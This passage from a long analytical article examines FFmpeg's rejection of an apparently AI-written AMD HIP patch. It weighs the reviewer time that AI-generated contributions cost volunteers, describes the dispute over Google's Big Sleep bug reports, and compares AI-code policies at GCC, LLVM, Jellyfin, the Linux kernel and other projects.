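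Vulkan also doesn't guarantee that a filter will work on every manufacturer's cards. FFmpeg 9.1 has a new Vulkan filter, `fruc_vulkan`, which adds frames to make motion smoother. It relies on an extension that only Nvidia provides, as HardverFokusz.hu notes, so it doesn't work on AMD cards.

They got a similar feature through AMF. Open Source For You's *FFmpeg 9.0 'Lei' Released With Expanded GPU Hardware Acceleration* (2026) lists an AMF filter for changing the frame rate, wider support for high dynamic range and a way of mapping hardware memory. It also lists AMF's picture enhancer, which Linuxiac and HardverFokusz.hu place in version 9.1. Either way, FFmpeg accepted several more pieces of AMD-only code in the months after it refused HIP.

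The developer who had sent the HIP patch went back to Direct3D 12. The commit message for the March 2026 deinterlacing filter includes a complete command that anyone with suitable hardware could use to test it. The command decodes, filters and encodes the video with Direct3D 12, so the frames can stay on the graphics card throughout.

AMD does not appear to have submitted HIP support to FFmpeg again. FFmpeg's history of filter changes up to mid-March 2026 contains no HIP filter, and Linuxiac's list of new features in FFmpeg 9.1 doesn't include HIP. GStreamer kept its HIP support, which Arch Linux distributes as a separate package, *gst-plugin-hip 1.28.8-1* (2026), dated October.

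## What reviewing AI-written code costs a volunteer project

FFmpeg could refuse AMD's patch because it already had Vulkan, but Zhao still had to read enough of the code to review it. An LLM can write several hundred lines in a few minutes. Before accepting them, a reviewer must work out what each line does, whether it is correct and what else it could break, which takes about as long as it did before LLMs.

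Contributors used to spend days writing a long patch. This limited the number of long patches and gave reviewers some reason to believe that the author understood the code. With AI, a contributor can skip that work and leave the reviewer as the first person to read the patch closely.

### The time needed for 745 lines

SmartBear, which sells code-review software, recommends reading at most 300 to 500 lines an hour and no more than about 400 in one sitting. It drew this advice from a study of reviews at Cisco, the network equipment maker. Suppose that one reviewer reads each of the patch's added lines once, at a steady speed within that range:

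```text
at 500 lines per hour:  745 ÷ 500 ≈ 1.5 hours
at 300 lines per hour:  745 ÷ 300 ≈ 2.5 hours
```

The two documents are probably quicker to read than code. But the estimate leaves out the time needed to write comments, reread corrected versions and find a Windows computer with a suitable AMD card. A second reviewer would roughly double the estimate.

The next table compares one patch of this size with ten. The author's time per patch, 15 minutes to generate it with an LLM and send it, is a guess.

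| | One patch | Ten patches |
|---|---|---|
| Author sends the AI's code unread | 15 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Author reads the code once, then sends it | 1.7 to 2.7 hours | 17 to 27 hours |
| Reviewer reads the code once | 1.5 to 2.5 hours | 15 to 25 hours |

A volunteer with five hours a week for reviews would need three to five weeks for the ten patches, while an author who read none of them could send them all in an afternoon. If the author reads everything first, author and reviewer spend about the same time, and one person can't easily send more than the project can review. This is the practical argument for Zhao's request for manual review, and it applies whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

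The AMD patch may well have taken FFmpeg less effort to review than this. A reviewer could raise the Vulkan objection after reading just the description, and PCGamesN mentions only one patch from AMD.

Michael Niedermayer, a long-standing FFmpeg developer, had proposed telling contributors that "tools should be used to reduce workload on maintainers not increase it" (Niedermayer (2025), in *[RFC] Introducing policies regarding "AI" contributions*). People who repeatedly sent poor patches might then wait longer for replies, which would shift more of the burden onto them. The delay could deter regular contributors, who want quick reviews, but would have little effect on a stranger who sends one patch and never returns.

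### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed measurements come from a mid-sized software firm. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there and 196,212 of their pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the firm's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their number of merged pull requests within a year.

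The average developer's pull requests roughly doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use it with the change among colleagues whose use stayed the same over those months. Their main estimate is that AI accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times, but the exact figure is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it.

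The firm's total pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so there were about twice as many per human reviewer. The firm filled the gap mostly with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

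The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number that reviewers approved without comment roughly doubled. So even at a firm that paid its reviewers and badly wanted more code, the amount of careful human review per person hardly changed.

The code does not seem to have got obviously worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change went in, its author was no more likely to send a bug fix than a new feature. These results are encouraging, and some evidence against the assumption that AI-written code is mostly rubbish. But He and colleagues point out that such measures miss security flaws and code that works now but is hard to maintain, two of the things FFmpeg's reviewers worry about most.

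AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to acceptance than others of similar size by the same author, and they received about 9% more comments.

### Why volunteers may fare worse

FFmpeg can't tell its volunteers to review more code the way a company can tell its staff. A company also knows its authors, who will usually still be there next month to repair what they broke, while FFmpeg can't be sure of that with an outside contributor.

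AI use also raised the firm's output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. FFmpeg dates from 2000, and much of its code is in C and assembly language, whereas the firm mainly used Ruby, TypeScript, Python and Go. FFmpeg may therefore gain less from AI than the firm did while facing the same rise in submissions.

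The submissions can also be much larger. The median AI-written pull request at the firm changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. AMD's patch was about eleven times the AI median.

Some of the reviewing may be paid, because some reviewers, apparently including Zhao, work for companies that benefit from the project. But those companies have little reason to pay for reviewing a competitor's or a stranger's code, so people would still have to review a large number of patches largely unpaid, in their spare time.

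*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examined more than 2,000 public code repositories belonging to AI developers and other large organisations. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that had no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces. That gap disappears if every contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few very prolific people cause it. The rate was below 30% for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once.

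### Acceptance and effort in open-source projects

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests from early 2025 that people had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with 567 that the same people had written without it for the same 157 open-source projects. Maintainers accepted 83.8% of the AI-assisted pull requests and 91.0% of the others. They merged 54.9% of the accepted AI-assisted ones without changes, compared with 58.5% of the others, and the rest needed similar amounts of revision. Common reasons for refusal were the size of the pull request and the existence of another solution, which is close to what happened to AMD.

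Comparing each contributor's AI-assisted pull requests with their own human-written ones is a good design because it largely removes differences in skill, but it also makes the result look better than a project open to strangers should expect. Watanabe and colleagues dropped 176 AI-assisted pull requests because they could not find enough human-written ones to match them with, so newcomers who submit only AI-written code are probably under-represented.

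Acceptance also depends on the tool. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) found average rates of 83% for OpenAI's Codex and 45% for GitHub's Copilot. Dividing the reading time for a patch of AMD's size by the acceptance rate gives the reviewing time a project would spend for each patch it accepts:

| Acceptance rate | At 500 lines per hour | At 300 lines per hour |
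|---|---|---|
| 91.0% (human, Watanabe and colleagues) | 1.6 hours | 2.7 hours |
| 83.8% (Claude Code, the same study) | 1.8 hours | 3.0 hours |
| 45% (Copilot) | 3.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

The first two rows differ little, so for contributors who already know a project, the number of patches probably matters much more than any drop in their quality. Low acceptance rates take up a lot of reviewers' time only if reviewers read every patch they reject.

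Earlier studies summarised in *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) found that reviewers abandoned many of the rejected agent-written pull requests, and that most of those closed without a comment on the code. Larger changes were less likely to be accepted. Ignoring a patch saves the reviewer time, but a contributor who checked the code carefully then gets no more feedback than one who didn't.

Because FFmpeg treats silence as approval, overloaded reviewers could let poor code in as well as keep good code waiting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without explicit review, and that those from people with little stake in the code got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from core members. A high acceptance rate can therefore result from a lack of review.

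It would help reviewers to know in advance which patches will take the most work. *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) trained several models to predict acceptance and review effort using only what is known when a pull request opens. The models predicted acceptance well but explained little of the variation in comments or waiting time, which seemed to depend heavily on who was available to review.

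*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) notes that studies disagree on whether AI-written pull requests are larger or smaller than human ones, and on whether maintainers accept them more or less often, even though many of the studies use the same dataset. The results depend on which agents and projects each study includes. None of these studies measured how many hours FFmpeg's reviewers spend reviewing code.

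### The dispute with Google

Three months before the AMD patch, FFmpeg had complained about a different kind of AI output, bug reports from Google. Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, had introduced a new rule in July 2025. Willis (2025) announced it as a trial that would also cover Big Sleep, the AI tool that Project Zero and Google DeepMind had built. Together with the deadlines in the policy of Google Project Zero (2019), it works like this:

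1. Google privately sends the project a detailed description of the flaw.
2. Within about a week, Google publishes the name of the project and product, the date of the report and the deadline for a fix. It gives no technical details.
3. If users can get a fix within 90 days, Google publishes the full report 30 days after the fix comes out.
4. If not, Google publishes the report on day 90 anyway.

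TechSpot says the rule requires researchers to disclose vulnerabilities within a week, which makes it sound harsher than it is. An attacker learns from the early notice that a flaw exists, but not where it is.

In August 2025 Big Sleep found a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for SANM, the video format used in some 1990s LucasArts games. The decoder stores a copy of a frame for later reuse. A specially made file could cause FFmpeg to free the copy's memory while the decoder was still using it, and the decoder would then write four bytes into the freed memory. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025), checking whether a file was in this format was enough to trigger the error. Google rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10, or high severity, although TechSpot calls it "medium-impact".

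Niedermayer (2025), in *[PATCH] ff-tmp-sanm-unhack (PR #20306)*, submitted a fix on 21 August and credited Big Sleep with the discovery. The fix consisted of three small changes that added 13 lines and removed 17 in total. The bug was very probably the one FFmpeg later complained about, since the tool and decoder are the same. If so, the 90-day deadline put little pressure on the project in this case, because the fix was ready long before the argument began.

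The argument broke out on X in October. On the 17th, FFmpeg's account posted that the project took security extremely seriously but that volunteers wrote the fixes. *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* (Rudra, 2025) reports that later that month the project asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar companies to run AI on "people's hobby code" and leave volunteers to fix what it found. The "CVE slop" post followed on the 31st. *FFmpeg To Google*, a summary of an article in The New Stack, says that by November the project had called on Google to fund it or stop burdening its maintainers with such bugs.

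FFmpeg was objecting to more than one report. PiunikaWeb (2025) says Google had announced about 20 Big Sleep findings across several open-source projects that August. FFmpeg decodes hundreds of formats, many of which hardly anyone uses. A commenter in the Hacker News forum discussion *FFmpeg dealing with a security researcher* said that after a flaw gets a CVE number, companies' scanning software can flag every copy of FFmpeg, and their engineers can then press the volunteers for a fix, even if nobody has ever exploited the flaw. According to TechSpot, Nick Wellnhofer stopped maintaining libxml2, a widely used library for reading XML files, because of the volume of minor security reports and the lack of pay.

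Other commenters in the same discussion replied that the bug was real and came with a file that reproduced it. An attacker can choose an obscure game format, and a website that accepts any video may pass it straight to FFmpeg, though some readers thought such a format could not matter much. One person said that FFmpeg disabled such old decoders by default, but another checked the version that Ubuntu distributes and found SANM on its list. Commenters also argued that finding flaws is a contribution for which a project would otherwise pay a great deal. TechSpot cites Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard, who defended publication as a public good even if it temporarily gives maintainers more work.

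The researchers' side seems right about the bug. It could corrupt memory, and keeping quiet would not have stopped anyone else from finding it. The CVE record lists no known exploitation but rates the potential technical impact of a successful attack as "total". FFmpeg has the better argument about who should fix it. Google could have sent the 13-line fix with its bug report. It relies on FFmpeg in Chrome and YouTube, had already paid for the difficult part, and employs plenty of people who could have written the fix.

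Google does not appear to have changed its rule in response, or to have promised fixes with future reports. Project Zero's policy page still describes the one-week notice as part of its 2025 trial. Google later had a similar problem. *Google benches open source bug bounty program* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google suspended the programme that paid outsiders for finding flaws in its open-source software, after a "significant rise" in AI submissions. A programme that pays for reports attracts more bad ones than FFmpeg's bug tracker would, but if Google found the volume too much, it is understandable that a project of FFmpeg's size would complain.

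### Why AMD's code was a different kind of burden

AMD sent code, which appeared to be what FFmpeg had wanted from Google. FFmpeg's anger at both companies therefore looks inconsistent, and an AMD employee who had followed the Google dispute might reasonably have expected a better reception.

But accepting AMD's HIP code would have given FFmpeg more to maintain, whereas a correct fix from Google would have reduced its work, because the project was already responsible for the SANM decoder.

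The reports were also easier to check than the patch. With a file that triggers the bug, a developer can run FFmpeg, see the failure, apply a fix and run it again. AMD's patch came with nothing similar to run, so a reviewer had to rely on reading. By that measure, Big Sleep's report was fairly good AI output. In both cases, FFmpeg can complain that a rich company used AI, or may have in AMD's case, for the easier part of a job and left the harder part to FFmpeg. For AMD, the complaint also depends on how much the developer had checked the patch, and its errors suggest that the checking was insufficient.

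### Bugs that AI tools helped FFmpeg fix

FFmpeg's developers had worked with automated bug reports for years without much fuss. In August 2025 they collected dozens of fixes for an old version. FFmpeg's *New commits on branch release/5.1* (2025) credits many of the bug discoveries to Google's OSS-Fuzz, a service that feeds random and damaged files to programs until something breaks. Another tool, Big Sleep, had found one of the bugs in July, which could make FFmpeg write one byte past the end of its allotted memory. Niedermayer fixed it and added, "A prettier solution is welcome!"

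On 31 October, the day of the "CVE slop" post, Niedermayer also proposed a fix for an error that a researcher had found in FFmpeg's WHIP code using ZeroPath, an AI security tool. The error was not in the functions for which the student had used AI. The fix replaced two lines. Three people approved it, including the WHIP code's author, but Kunhya called both the original and the fix "weird". Niedermayer agreed and said a better fix could come later. Jack, another contributor, then opened a separate pull request with one. The accurate two-line change took up the time of at least five people, so line counts alone can be a poor guide to how much time a review takes.

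FFmpeg was much happier with Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos Preview model found a 16-year-old bug in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. According to MalwareTips' *FFmpeg thanks Anthropic’s Claude Mythos for real 16-year bug fix*, FFmpeg's X account noted approvingly that "there are real patches they sent". Anthropic had supplied fixes along with its findings, as FFmpeg had asked Google to do, and FFmpeg evidently didn't object to the use of AI. Anthropic was also offering $100 million in computing credits and donations for open-source security work.

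More reports are likely. *AI otkrio više od 20 zero-day ranjivosti starih dve decenije* (2026), a Serbian news item from June, says a security start-up's AI agent found 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities in FFmpeg by itself. If each took only two hours to confirm, fix and review, that would be 42 hours of work. The project could hardly object to reports that lead to safer software for its users, but someone has to find the time to handle them.

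### AI as a reviewer

AI could save some of that time. An LLM given AMD's patch might well have flagged the mismatched names in the loader or the conflicting build commands. The maintainers would still have had to decide whether FFmpeg should support HIP, because that depends on what they are willing to look after.

The evidence on AI reviewers is still thin. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewers covered most pull requests without an obvious rise in faults, but automated accounts wrote about half of all review comments, and people had to decide which to act on. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that research on code-review agents has found that they focus more on style than on deeper problems. A volunteer maintainer could end up having to read both long AI-written patches and long AI-written reviews of them.

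The best time to use such a tool is probably before submission. If AMD's developer had run one on the patch and fixed the problems it found, AMD would have paid for the computing and the developer would have sorted the good suggestions from the bad. Zhao would have received a shorter patch with fewer mistakes.

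## Rules for AI-written code, applied to this patch

FFmpeg's developers argued about AI-written code six months before AMD submitted its patch, apparently without agreeing on a rule. Other projects' rules range from refusing such code to treating an LLM like any other tool. Some of these rules work only if a reviewer can find out whether AI wrote a patch, while others would have let FFmpeg send back AMD's 745 lines whether or not AI wrote them.

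### FFmpeg's debate of July 2025

On 1 July 2025, Alexander Strasser (2025), in *[RFC] Introducing policies regarding "AI" contributions*, asked FFmpeg's mailing list to work towards a policy. FFmpeg had already rejected one set of patches whose author had marked them as AI-generated, but its developers had never discussed AI contributions in general. Strasser objected that AI code often looked plausible but was subtly wrong, and that the people who had to find and fix the errors were often not the ones who had submitted it. Strasser also thought it might breach somebody's licence, and that this risk was sometimes negligible for small changes but high for complete components.

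Gyan Doshi (2025) replied within half an hour that FFmpeg could not keep out AI-written code unless the contributor marked it or it had obvious signs of AI use. At best, Doshi wrote, the project could require contributors to disclose AI use and take responsibility for the result.

Kacper Michajlow (2025) saw no point even in disclosing AI use. Legal questions aside, Michajlow wanted reviewers to judge code only by its quality, and compared a "made by an LLM" label to a note about the author's text editor and keyboard. Michajlow also asked how anyone could detect AI code, but four weeks later helped detect some in the WHIP case. Even then, Michajlow asked only for a good review.

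Leo Izen (2025) wanted a complete ban on AI-written code for legal reasons. Izen expected reviewers to catch poor code anyway, but nobody in the discussion could say what the law allowed. Izen thought refusing AI code might be safer than hiring a lawyer to find out how to permit it.

Rémi Denis-Courmont (2025) thought the existing rules were enough, because FFmpeg could already reject bad patches and its licence terms already covered copied code. He also doubted that anyone could define "AI" clearly, since programmers had long used tools that complete a line or fill in routine code. He considered the risk of LLMs one day overwhelming FFmpeg's reviewers too speculative to need a rule yet. Strasser feared it could happen, because FFmpeg had long been short of reviewers, and added that even an unenforceable policy would give the project a page to show people who sent in AI code.

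Unlike Izen, Michael Niedermayer (2025) wanted to make FFmpeg easier for AI tools to use. He proposed giving them fixed copies of the project's code, bug tracker and mailing list. He argued that tools with access to FFmpeg's own code would be more likely to reuse it, while tools without access would take code from forums and other places with unsuitable licences.

FFmpeg does not appear to have adopted a rule on AI since then, so Denis-Courmont's position prevailed by default. The AMD case partly supports it, because FFmpeg needed only ordinary review to refuse the patch. But Strasser also had a good point about having a page to show people. A published rule would have told AMD's developer in advance whether to mention AI, and Zhao could have asked about it routinely.

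### Two copyright problems

Strasser and Izen were worried about copying, because LLMs are trained on published code under many licences and can reproduce parts of it. FFmpeg publishes most of its code under the LGPL, which lets anyone use and change the code but requires them to share their changes when they distribute it. If an LLM reproduced code with a conflicting licence, its owner could demand that FFmpeg remove it.

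Denis-Courmont replied that people have always been able to copy code and submit it as their own. The compiler project LLVM took a similar view in the policy that Strasser quoted in July 2025. Contributors could use AI if they had the right to license the result, and LLVM would remove anything that broke this rule. Strasser objected that somebody using an LLM usually can't tell whether they have that right. This is a good objection, because somebody using an LLM may copy code without knowing it, unlike a person who copies by hand.

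Nicolas George (2025) thought copying was a problem only when somebody submitted an LLM's output unchanged, and he expected that code to be bad enough to reject anyway. That assumption was risky even then, since copied code can be very good, and better models have made it riskier.

It is also unclear whether anyone owns code that an LLM has written. According to the blog post *What the GCC AI policy actually says, and the debate around it* (2026), this was the main reason for the AI policy of GCC, a widely used collection of compilers. GCC uses the GPL, a stricter relative of the LGPL, and both licences depend on copyright. If nobody owns the copyright in some code, nobody can make a company follow the code's licence. The US Copyright Office has concluded that copyright requires a human author and that prompting alone is unlikely to be enough. It also says that a person who uses AI as a tool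 and controls the creative parts of the work can have copyright in it.

LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a post on a personal blog, goes much further, arguing that nobody will be able to enforce the GPL on Linux in the United States if the kernel's developers stop recording which code came from LLMs. This seems too strong. The official guidance that the blogger quotes lets people claim copyright in their own contributions to a partly AI-generated work, and Linux contains decades of code from before LLMs. A company that copied the whole kernel would copy that code too. The worry is more reasonable for a new component that an LLM wrote almost entirely.

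Neither problem looks serious for AMD's patch. If an LLM wrote all of it and nobody owns it, FFmpeg could still have used it, but could not have stopped a company from putting the same lines into a closed-source program. Much of the loader is function names and error codes that have to match AMD's library, so FFmpeg would have lost little. The one visible problem with credit is that the CUDA header's author is not named. That has nothing to do with AI, and a reviewer could have objected to it.

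### Refusal

GCC has the most carefully defined rule for refusing AI-written code. GCC (2026) approved a working group on 24 April, after contributors began sending code written wholly or partly by LLMs, and its steering committee announced the resulting policy on 29 July. Under the *AI Policy*, maintainers decline any "legally significant" contribution that includes or derives from an LLM's output.

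The GNU project, which includes GCC, already had guidelines that treat changes of about 15 lines or more of code or text as legally significant for copyright. Small changes by the same person can add up to that threshold, as It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly* notes. GCC's maintainers may accept AI-written changes below the threshold if the contributor marks them. They may also accept AI-written test cases of any size, since a bad test is much easier to remove than bad code in the compiler.

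Contributors may still use LLMs for research, debugging and finding bugs, as long as the output does not end up in the patch. They may also use them for translation or grammar if they check the result. Whoever submits a patch must understand it and be prepared to answer questions about it. GCC will review the policy by the start of 2027.

Slashdot's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code* (2026) reports that editing an LLM's code by hand does not make it acceptable under GCC's policy. Zhao asked AMD's developer for human judgment and cleanup, but under GCC's rule a large AI-written patch would still be unacceptable after the cleanup. It is less clear how GCC would treat a method that George considered harmless, in which a programmer uses an LLM to try out an unfamiliar system and then rewrites the working code properly.

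Gentoo, a Linux distribution, banned AI-assisted contributions in 2024. Strasser thought a similar rule might be appropriate for FFmpeg. A newer example is SDL_mixer, a library for playing sounds in games. Gordon (2026), in *[PATCH] policy*, added a checkbox to its pull requests where contributors confirm that they wrote the code themselves and that none of it came from an LLM.

With a tick box, contributors have to say whether they used AI before a reviewer has any reason to be suspicious, though they can still lie. If FFmpeg had used one, AMD's developer would have had to answer directly, and Zhao would not have had to guess from the comments.

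Guix, another free-software project, considered a rule that would have accepted mechanical output, such as automatic conversions, and rejected anything creative enough for copyright to apply, but the proposal did not pass. A line count is much easier to apply, but the Guix rule fits the legal concern better, because a list of 70 error codes is long but involves hardly any creative choice.

People disagree about whether refusal rules work. The blog post on GCC's policy quotes a commenter who argues that such rules "punish honesty", because contributors lose their patches only if they admit to using AI. A maintainer of Linux's manual pages reports better results. When he told contributors that he suspected AI, they admitted it, and some rewrote their patches by hand while others left. But he could only confront the people he suspected, so his experience doesn't show how many he missed.

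The Software Freedom Conservancy (SFC), a US charity that supports open-source projects and helps enforce their licences, published recommendations on using LLMs for open-source contributions in June 2026, after four years of work. SFC's *Facing LLM-gen-AI in FOSS* (2026) explains that its committee had come to see outright bans as a poor strategy unless projects combined them with other measures. Because SFC enforces licences, it has good reason to take the ownership problem seriously, so its doubts about bans deserve more weight than those of someone who simply likes the tools.

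### Human review

In July 2025 LLVM encouraged contributors to review all generated code before submitting it, so that they could answer questions about it. In its policy, LLVM called it a poor use of "limited project resources" to review code that the contributor did not understand. Zhao asked something very similar of AMD's developer six months later.

The rules of Jellyfin, an open-source media server, are much more specific. A contributor may use an LLM to help write code but must:

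- keep the change small and focused, and split large pull requests into several commits
- remove unhelpful comments and other mess before submitting it
- explain in their own words what the change does and why
- check that the code builds and runs, and test the function it changes
- understand the code well enough to discuss it and make the changes that reviewers ask for

Jellyfin's reviewers can also reject any pull request that is too large or complicated to review, whether or not the contributor used an LLM.

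Contributors may not post an LLM's output as a description, comment or bug report, except as a translation if they have trouble expressing themselves in English. In that case, they should say they used an LLM and, if possible, include the original text. This exception is sensible for an international project, and it could have applied to AMD's developer, who seems to have been writing in a second language.

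Jellyfin's rules, however, treat excessive comments and certain formatting faults as signs of "pure LLM output", so a person who over-comments by hand could be falsely accused of submitting AI-generated code. The project could reject such a patch without that risk by objecting only that the comments are needless.

Human review also depends on the contributor staying around. The blog post on GCC quotes the developer of HAProxy, a program that distributes network traffic between servers. He thinks the main problem with AI-written code is responsibility, because people can send it from throwaway accounts and then disappear, leaving nobody to answer bug reports. This concern applies only weakly to AMD's developer, who contributed to FFmpeg both before and after the dispute.

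### Disclosure

The Linux kernel's developers have tried disclosure on the largest scale. Earlier in 2026 they began asking contributors to add an `Assisted-by` line to the description of any patch that an LLM had helped to write. At first the line had to name the tool and the exact model. On 1 July, Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, removed the model names because they gave software companies free advertising and reviewers little useful information. The line became:

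```text
Assisted-by: LLM
```

By then some developers wanted to drop the disclosure rule altogether. In the thread *Re: [PATCH RFC] coding-assistants: simplify attribution* (2026), one wrote that nobody could enforce it, because a contributor could always deny using an LLM and nobody could prove otherwise. Honest contributors would then be worse off than those who hid their use, and would stop disclosing. Another replied that hiding it was also risky, because maintainers who noticed would trust that person less and examine their later patches more strictly.

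Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's senior maintainers, defended the tag in July 2026. He said it was useful for many patches in his part of the kernel, and that anyone who lied when he asked about AI was responsible for doing so. By October he had changed his mind. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) gives the figures behind a new proposal to remove the requirement. About 10% of the 18,533 commits in the version then in development had the tag, but developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors had not heard of the rule, and others deliberately ignored it.

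A simple calculation shows why the tag was of limited use. Suppose that every tag was accurate and that AI had really helped with 30 or 50 of every 100 commits:

```text
10 of every 100 commits have the tag, so 90 do not

AI helped with 30:  (30 − 10) ÷ 90 = 22% of untagged commits used AI
AI helped with 50:  (50 − 10) ÷ 90 = 44% of untagged commits used AI
```

Although a tag was good evidence of AI use, a missing tag was very weak evidence that AI wasn't used. The missing tag on AMD's patch is even weaker evidence, because FFmpeg had not asked for one.

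Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported on 15 October that the key maintainers had decided to remove the AI tag requirement, and the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* has since dropped its section on the tag. Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, according to an LWN passage quoted by LPAR, but they agreed that this belongs in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches, and not in the permanent history. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* explains that disclosure helps reviewers use their limited time better by showing them which parts came from a tool.

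The Linux kernel project now relies mainly on making people responsible for the code they submit. A person must review all AI-generated code, make sure that it complies with the licence, and add a `Signed-off-by` line, which certifies that they have the right to submit it. AI agents may not add that line. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and leads its development, rejects any rule against particular tools, and suggested sarcastically that the project might as well ban compilers. He expects developers to understand what they submit. The kernel also has more help with reviewing than FFmpeg is likely to get. Posch reports that kernel developers run several leading AI models on each patch and have a budget for using Meta's.

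Other projects have come to different conclusions about disclosure. systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, dropped its disclosure requirement after one of its developers decided that good programmers' AI-assisted code couldn't be distinguished from other code. KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards, has a *Tool-Generated Content Policy* that requires contributors to disclose when a tool created a meaningful amount of their code, documentation, merge request descriptions or review comments. They should also mention a tool that only found the problem they are fixing.

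### AMD's patch under each rule

The table shows how these rules would apply to the first version of pull request #21595 if AI wrote the whole patch, and if the developer wrote it without AI. LLVM's rule is the July 2025 version.

| Rule | If AI wrote the patch | If the developer wrote it without AI |
|---|---|---|
| GCC (refusal) | Reviewers refuse it, if they can establish that AI wrote it | The ban does not apply |
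| SDL_mixer (refusal and a tick box) | The developer has to admit it or make a false statement | The developer ticks the box truthfully |
| LLVM (human review) | Reviewers can object that the developer did not check the output properly | Ordinary review applies |
| Jellyfin (human review and testing) | Reviewers send it back as too large, badly tested and over-commented | Reviewers send it back for the same reasons |
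| Linux kernel (responsibility and disclosure) | The developer should have disclosed the AI use and reviewed all the code | Ordinary review applies |

GCC's rule depends most on knowing whether AI wrote the code. AMD's patch is about 50 times the 15-line threshold, so the rule would clearly ban it if AI had written it. Otherwise, the ban would not apply, and reviewers would have to find the mismatched names in the loader and the default for the wrong chip in the usual way. A reviewer who could not tell whether AI had written the patch would have to accept the developer's word or refuse code that might be entirely handwritten.

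AI may also have written only part of the patch. If an LLM wrote just the two documents, their 154 added lines would still be about ten times GCC's threshold, which covers text as well as code. But GCC would allow the documents if the developer had written them in another language, used an LLM only to translate them, and checked the translation. The finished text could look the same in both cases, so a reviewer would have to ask the developer how it was written.

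Disclosure rules handle partial use much better. For instance, the developer could have said that an LLM drafted the instructions, and Zhao would have known to check them closely against the build script. That might have exposed the missing `--enable-nonfree` option. But disclosure alone would not have corrected any mistakes, and a developer who made the same ones without AI would have had nothing to disclose.

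Jellyfin's rules would have caught the most faults in both columns. AMD's developer could have met, at least superficially, the requirement that the code build and run. But to test the function the patch was supposed to add, the developer would have had to write a small program that used the loader, which would have exposed the mismatched names. Under the rule on large pull requests, the developer would also have had to separate the build changes from the loader. The developer handled review feedback fairly well, answering Zhao and offering to remove the comments.

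Most of this would not have been new to FFmpeg, which already asks in its manual for small, self-contained changes and for tests. Denis-Courmont was therefore largely right about quality, since FFmpeg could have sent the patch back under its written rules without mentioning AI. It could not use those rules to determine whether AI had been involved, which was the part of the complaint that drew public attention.

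The Linux kernel's instructions require AI assistants that find and fix bugs to state plainly what they could not build, test or reproduce. A similar rule for everyone who submits a patch to FFmpeg would have been useful. AMD's developer might then have written that FFmpeg compiled on Windows but that no program had yet used the loader or run a GPU kernel. Zhao could have asked for a test before reading the patch in detail.

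No rule on AI would have changed the objection about Vulkan, which had nothing to do with how the developer wrote or tested the patch.

Written rules can also affect how a project treats the people it suspects. GCC begins its policy by asking everyone to assume that contributors are acting in good faith and to guide those who haven't followed the rules. Even under this strict ban, a maintainer who suspected AMD's developer should ask about the code and explain the policy. FFmpeg's post on X would be hard to justify by that standard, whatever the answer.

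### AI-assisted code for older AMD cards

A few months after FFmpeg refused the HIP patch, Linux developers were using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, to clean up the R600 driver for much older AMD graphics chips, the Radeon HD 2000 to HD 6000 series. In June, Klotz (2026) described this in *Linux developers are using AI vibe coding to keep vintage AMD GPUs* as AI helping to maintain the kernel's drivers. "Vibe coding" usually means describing a program to an AI and accepting the result with little inspection. Cleaning up an existing driver could involve much more human work than that, so the headline is weak evidence of how the developers used Copilot.

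If the changes had been submitted to the Linux kernel, its rules at the time would have required an `Assisted-by` line naming the tool and model, and a person would have had to review the code and sign it off. Reviewers would have known about the AI from the start, whereas Zhao could judge only from the style of AMD's patch.

The R600 developers were also working on an existing driver. They were responsible for it with or without AI, and simpler code would leave them with less to maintain. They could run the old and new versions on the same card and compare the results, whereas FFmpeg had no working HIP code to compare AMD's patch with.

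It is unclear how much of the R600 code Copilot wrote or how thoroughly the developers tested it. Testing would have been difficult because the oldest of these cards date from 2007 and few developers are likely to have one from each series.
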